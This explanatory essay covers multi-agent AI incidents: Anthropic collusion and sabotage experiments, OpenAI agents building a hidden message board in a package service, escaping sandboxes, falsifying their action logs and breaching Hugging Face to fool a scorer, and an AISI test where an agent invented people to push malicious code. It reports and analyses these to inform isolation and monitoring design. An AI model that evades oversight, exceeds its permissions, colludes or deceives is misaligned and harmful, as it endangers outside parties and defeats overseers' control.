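Removing agents' communication channel doesn't necessarily stop them from coordinating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

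Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with equal costs can also reach the same price by undercutting one another until little profit is left. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the prices stayed, so the size of the harm is unknown.

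The public list worked as a shared store, because each agent could read the others' price changes and respond with its own. Cutting this link would have meant hiding prices from sellers, which is difficult in a market where customers need to see them. The same problem arises whenever agents share a code repository, a job queue or, as at OpenAI, a package service. If agents need the shared environment for their work, the designer can't remove it, but can restrict what they write there or how quickly others can read it.

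Copies of the same model can also act alike without any link between them. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a game-building project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could similarly cause many agents to misbehave at once. Separating the agents would not prevent this, because nothing would have to pass between them.

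### Conflict and truce between three agents

Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible instructions. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of the agents knew about the others at first. Each run lasted up to four hours.

The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent forced the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up.

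In other runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions and agreed to a truce. Many communicated through commit messages, the short notes that accompany changes to code, or text files on the shared machine. They apologised, removed their malicious scripts and asked for a person to decide.

Each model was tested in 120 runs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The choice of model had a very large effect here too. But the 98% covers only how the conflict ended. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reversing course, which could do real damage on a company's live system.

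Agents can also reach a truce without doing what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent using Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

Denying agents permission to lock accounts or stop another user's programs could have prevented much of this conflict. Separate copies of the program would have avoided it altogether, at least until someone had to choose between the copies. Removing the commit messages and shared files would have been a mistake, because the agents could still have sabotaged one another but would have lost their means of making peace.

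### Links that carry corrections

Restricting communication can block warnings as well as bad examples. When an honest agent in Vaid's study posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of cheating agents fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In a separate experiment with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. In the networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

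The warning had to come early and in the right place to reduce cheating. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference. A team might therefore benefit from a separate warning channel that agents read before they see one another's work, though Vaid did not test this design as a whole.

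For some tasks, isolation is the better choice. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone without the sentence about acceptance, and agents that can't see others cheat don't need warnings to counter the example. The case for keeping links between agents is stronger when they depend on a common resource. Anthropic gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents sent up to 30 requests a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but cautions that its effect depends on the model and its instructions.

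Agents can fail to correct a mistake even when they have an open channel between them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had the links they needed, but members often failed to share facts that only they knew, or the others stuck with the apparent consensus.

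## The message board built by OpenAI's agents

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing built a channel that nobody had intended them to have, whereas the groups in Anthropic's experiments used channels that researchers had given them. About 700 of the OpenAI agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep it apart from the other agents. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them download packages from its own copy of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. OpenAI gave many of them the same login, which also let them write files that other agents could find, so Artifactory linked agents in separate sandboxes.

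### From the first note to the July shutdown

OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the service began to find notes like this and add their own. The shared login already let them read and write, so they didn't have to break into anything.

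Over the next two months, agents exploited software flaws and used leaked login details to reach the internet, take control of Artifactory and enter Hugging Face's systems. Some also altered records of their own actions.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two occasions when OpenAI's staff noticed the board but did not stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using it and found that agents had accessed the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

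The message board stayed in use until late on 4 July, when heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. While investigating the outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline on 5 July and replaced it the next day with a fresh copy that had none of the old messages. They also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the route that the agents had used to take control, and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

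These repairs dealt with the break-in, but the agents still shared a single service where any of them could leave something for the others to read.

### The rebuilt board and the attack on Hugging Face

Agents were exchanging messages again on 8 July. OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to investigate what happened next: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that the agents now wrote their messages as folder names in Artifactory, which took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

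Agents had started a smaller, even simpler board a few hours earlier. They asked Artifactory to fetch web pages with made-up names, and the service stored those names where other agents could see them. A service that only fetches things on request can therefore carry messages if its users can see a record of each other's requests.

Wiping the old messages also hadn't changed the models. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anything the research model had learned in training about looking for other agents would have survived the wipe.

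The agent that founded the main board had concluded that its ExploitGym task was impossible, and it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Early on 12 July many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then, the agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

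Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain control of the service. This activity set off another security alert, which OpenAI investigated, and only on 20 July did it discover that its own agents might have attacked Hugging Face.

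### How agents shared discoveries and work

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part.

The board let agents build on one another's discoveries. Its founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login details. A day later, another agent took up the search and found some. That agent also found the first way into the servers. A second agent then repeated the method and posted it. A third dropped its own project to set up a place on the board for organising the attack, and hundreds more then joined in.

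A calculation with invented numbers shows why this sharing matters. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 700 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.07%. If the 700 share what they find, each discovery has to be made only once, and the group has a 99.7% chance of getting all three. Real discoveries aren't independent, but the advantage of sharing grows quickly with the number of discoveries an attack needs.

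The advantage may be smaller in practice. Anderson cites Anthropic results in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents using the same amount of computation. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where one discovery often depends on another. The attack on Hugging Face fits that expectation. Wijk and colleagues also think the agents reached milestones together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But they caution that the agents never achieved their main goal in the period studied, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them from it.

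The agents also divided up their work. On 9 July the founder passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, became a hub. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

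Removing this one hub might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated. Activity fell sharply after those coordinators stopped on 12 July, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that the fall can't show how much the group depended on its hubs.

The agents invented rules as problems came up. They used "hold" and "veto" messages to avoid interfering with each other's work, and set up personal mailboxes when the main list grew too long. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

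Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its score was already worthless but its results would save hundreds of others. Some of these experiments sent information back to the board after the volunteer had submitted its work and stopped running, so an agent working alone could not have learned from them.

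Agents also occasionally used the board to restrain each other. An agent that had gained access to a stranger's email account asked whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But such objections rarely limited what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to do it. OpenAI could give agents an obvious way to report such activity, though nobody knows whether these agents would have used it.

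### Why agents joined the attack

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Of everyone who used the board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 out of 1,200 (58%) joined in.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task within hours of the board's creation. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. They hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most press coverage instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

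They were mistaken. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers. The agents had spread this false belief through the board along with their real discoveries.

An AI model sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
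|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because of an assignment or a division of work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of work, and fewer still wanted to help others, so most agents weren't just following orders. But the board may have influenced them in ways these reasons don't capture. By then its members had spent days working on how to fool the scorer, and a newcomer could easily have adopted that goal.

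Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of agents' reasoning and actions, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators believe these records contain just over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents also communicated in a few other places. About 7% of the records contain small falsifications that the agents made as tests, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

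The records were far too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but weren't confident they would have detected a lie. The figure of 97 out of 100 in the table comes from this kind of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to check it in detail.

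OpenAI chose the period to be investigated and agreed on the questions with the investigators. The investigation left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and almost everything before 7 July. The research model was no longer available to test. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the report partly because they wanted companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators.

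### Agents that were already looking for ways to cheat

Anderson argues that the figure of over 90% does not show that the board turned well-behaved agents into attackers, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The board's members were therefore a selected group, and may have followed their peers because this helped to justify what they were already doing.

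Wijk and colleagues' account supports him. The agents that found the board had usually received an impossible task and were searching Artifactory for a way around it. The incident also had no comparison group of similar agents that never saw the board. Controlled experiments on the spread of cheating are better evidence that one agent's example can change another's behavior.

Still, the agents' earlier willingness to cheat can't fully explain the attack. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds switched from other projects within hours. Many had probably arrived prepared to cheat on a test, but the board gave them a target, working tools and the example of others.

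### Impossible tasks and training for teamwork

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

An unsolved task may still be solvable, but ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents with larger computing budgets for reasoning were also more likely to use the board. A hard task gave these agents a reason to look for another way, and they had plenty of time to find one.

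Removing broken tasks would therefore have prevented many agents from searching for the board, without changing who could reach whom. Removing all of them would be hard. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended, and the first note in May came from an agent whose task depended on a missing file.

Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it trained the research model to be especially persistent and collaborative. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised channels without the tool and training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.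 In the same run, the model increasingly learned to probe its surroundings when its normal tools failed.

One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that this training might explain why agents accepted requests from strangers on the board, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the idea further. If the researcher is right, OpenAI taught the agents to collaborate and then put them in an environment where isolation depended on their not collaborating.

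### What OpenAI's usual safeguards might have changed

OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products to measure the models' full abilities. It later tested what some of those safeguards would have done.

- With the system prompt (standing instructions) and software that OpenAI uses for its programming product, Codex, models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.
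- Codex's automatic review, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.
- A monitor that reads agents' reasoning, which OpenAI has introduced since the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These results strongly support remedies other than isolation. Changing instructions takes very little effort, and it reduced break-ins a hundredfold, a larger effect than almost any that topology had in the experiments on teams of agents. If the 700 attackers had acted independently, the same reduction would have left about seven.

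The agents did not act independently, though, and one agent's discovery was enough to let hundreds of others in. Seven willing agents might still have found a way in, or they might have been too few to make the necessary discoveries or attract followers. OpenAI's estimates can't settle this. The company calls its results for instructions and automatic review preliminary, and it doesn't say whether agents in the test of instructions had access to a board full of advice from others.

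Instructions alone had already failed once to restrain the agents. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues examined the instructions and say the wording clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The agents understood the rule and put great effort into getting round it. OpenAI's production instructions may work better because they tell a model to stay within bounds in general, instead of restricting how it solves one task.

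Ordinary output filters would have been less useful here than automatic review. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but the task in ExploitGym is to write attacks, so the filters would also have blocked the test itself. Automatic review can check whether an action goes beyond the task.

Even with a better monitor, staff would have needed a rule for when to stop a run, since they had let one continue after the alert of 27 June.

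### Changes to isolation and monitoring

In the first days after identifying its agents, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, stopped ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes. By the end of July it had also shut down the research model and closely related models.

Under OpenAI's longer-term plan, as of 26 August, high-risk agents will work inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions. These agents are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled cache of web content for specific work. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

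The plan treats shared services mainly as a route out to the internet, but they can also link the agents to one another. Even a web cache could do this if one agent can see traces of another's requests, as the board made from invented page names showed. OpenAI could avoid the problem by giving each agent its own temporary copy of the packages and pages it needs. That would take more storage and computing power and make it harder for agents to benefit from one another's legitimate work, though they were never supposed to do that in these tests.

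OpenAI now also monitors agents' reasoning during the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June. OpenAI was also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

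Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model can fail together. OpenAI's plan doesn't specify which models do the monitoring.

### Mythos 5 agents on GitHub

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents in a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinated through a public website. The test measured how well models could attack a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and, unlike OpenAI, had deliberately given the agents internet access.

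In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, and none tried to break out. They found one another's work on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. One agent posted messages there offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. *UK Cyber Test*, a security company's blog post by Gooding, adds that a shared code repository became a message board for agents in separate runs.

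It isn't clear how deliberate the sharing was at first. According to Gooding, one agent published the key to its GitHub account so that its own program could use it, and other agents then found the key and took over the account. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent leaked its login details on purpose so that other agents in the same test could reuse them.

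Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so the tendency to build such channels isn't unique to OpenAI's models. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models for teamwork in a similar way, but this isn't confirmed. He also considers the coordination in AISI's test less serious than that among OpenAI's agents.

The worst action in the British test depended very little on other agents. During a 34.5-hour run, one Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. Stopping the agents from posting on public websites would have prevented this, but keeping them apart would not have.

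As at OpenAI, some of the tasks were faulty. In several runs, an error in the instructions led agents to wrongly believe that they couldn't succeed without going beyond the test. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving real people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told this.

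AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It now plans to require a specific justification for that access, control more precisely which parts of the network agents can reach, check that its tasks are solvable, and monitor tests as they run so that it can block actions. A list of approved websites would limit whom the agents can harm, but agents could still communicate if they could leave messages on any of those sites, as OpenAI's agents did on Artifactory, which was also an approved service.
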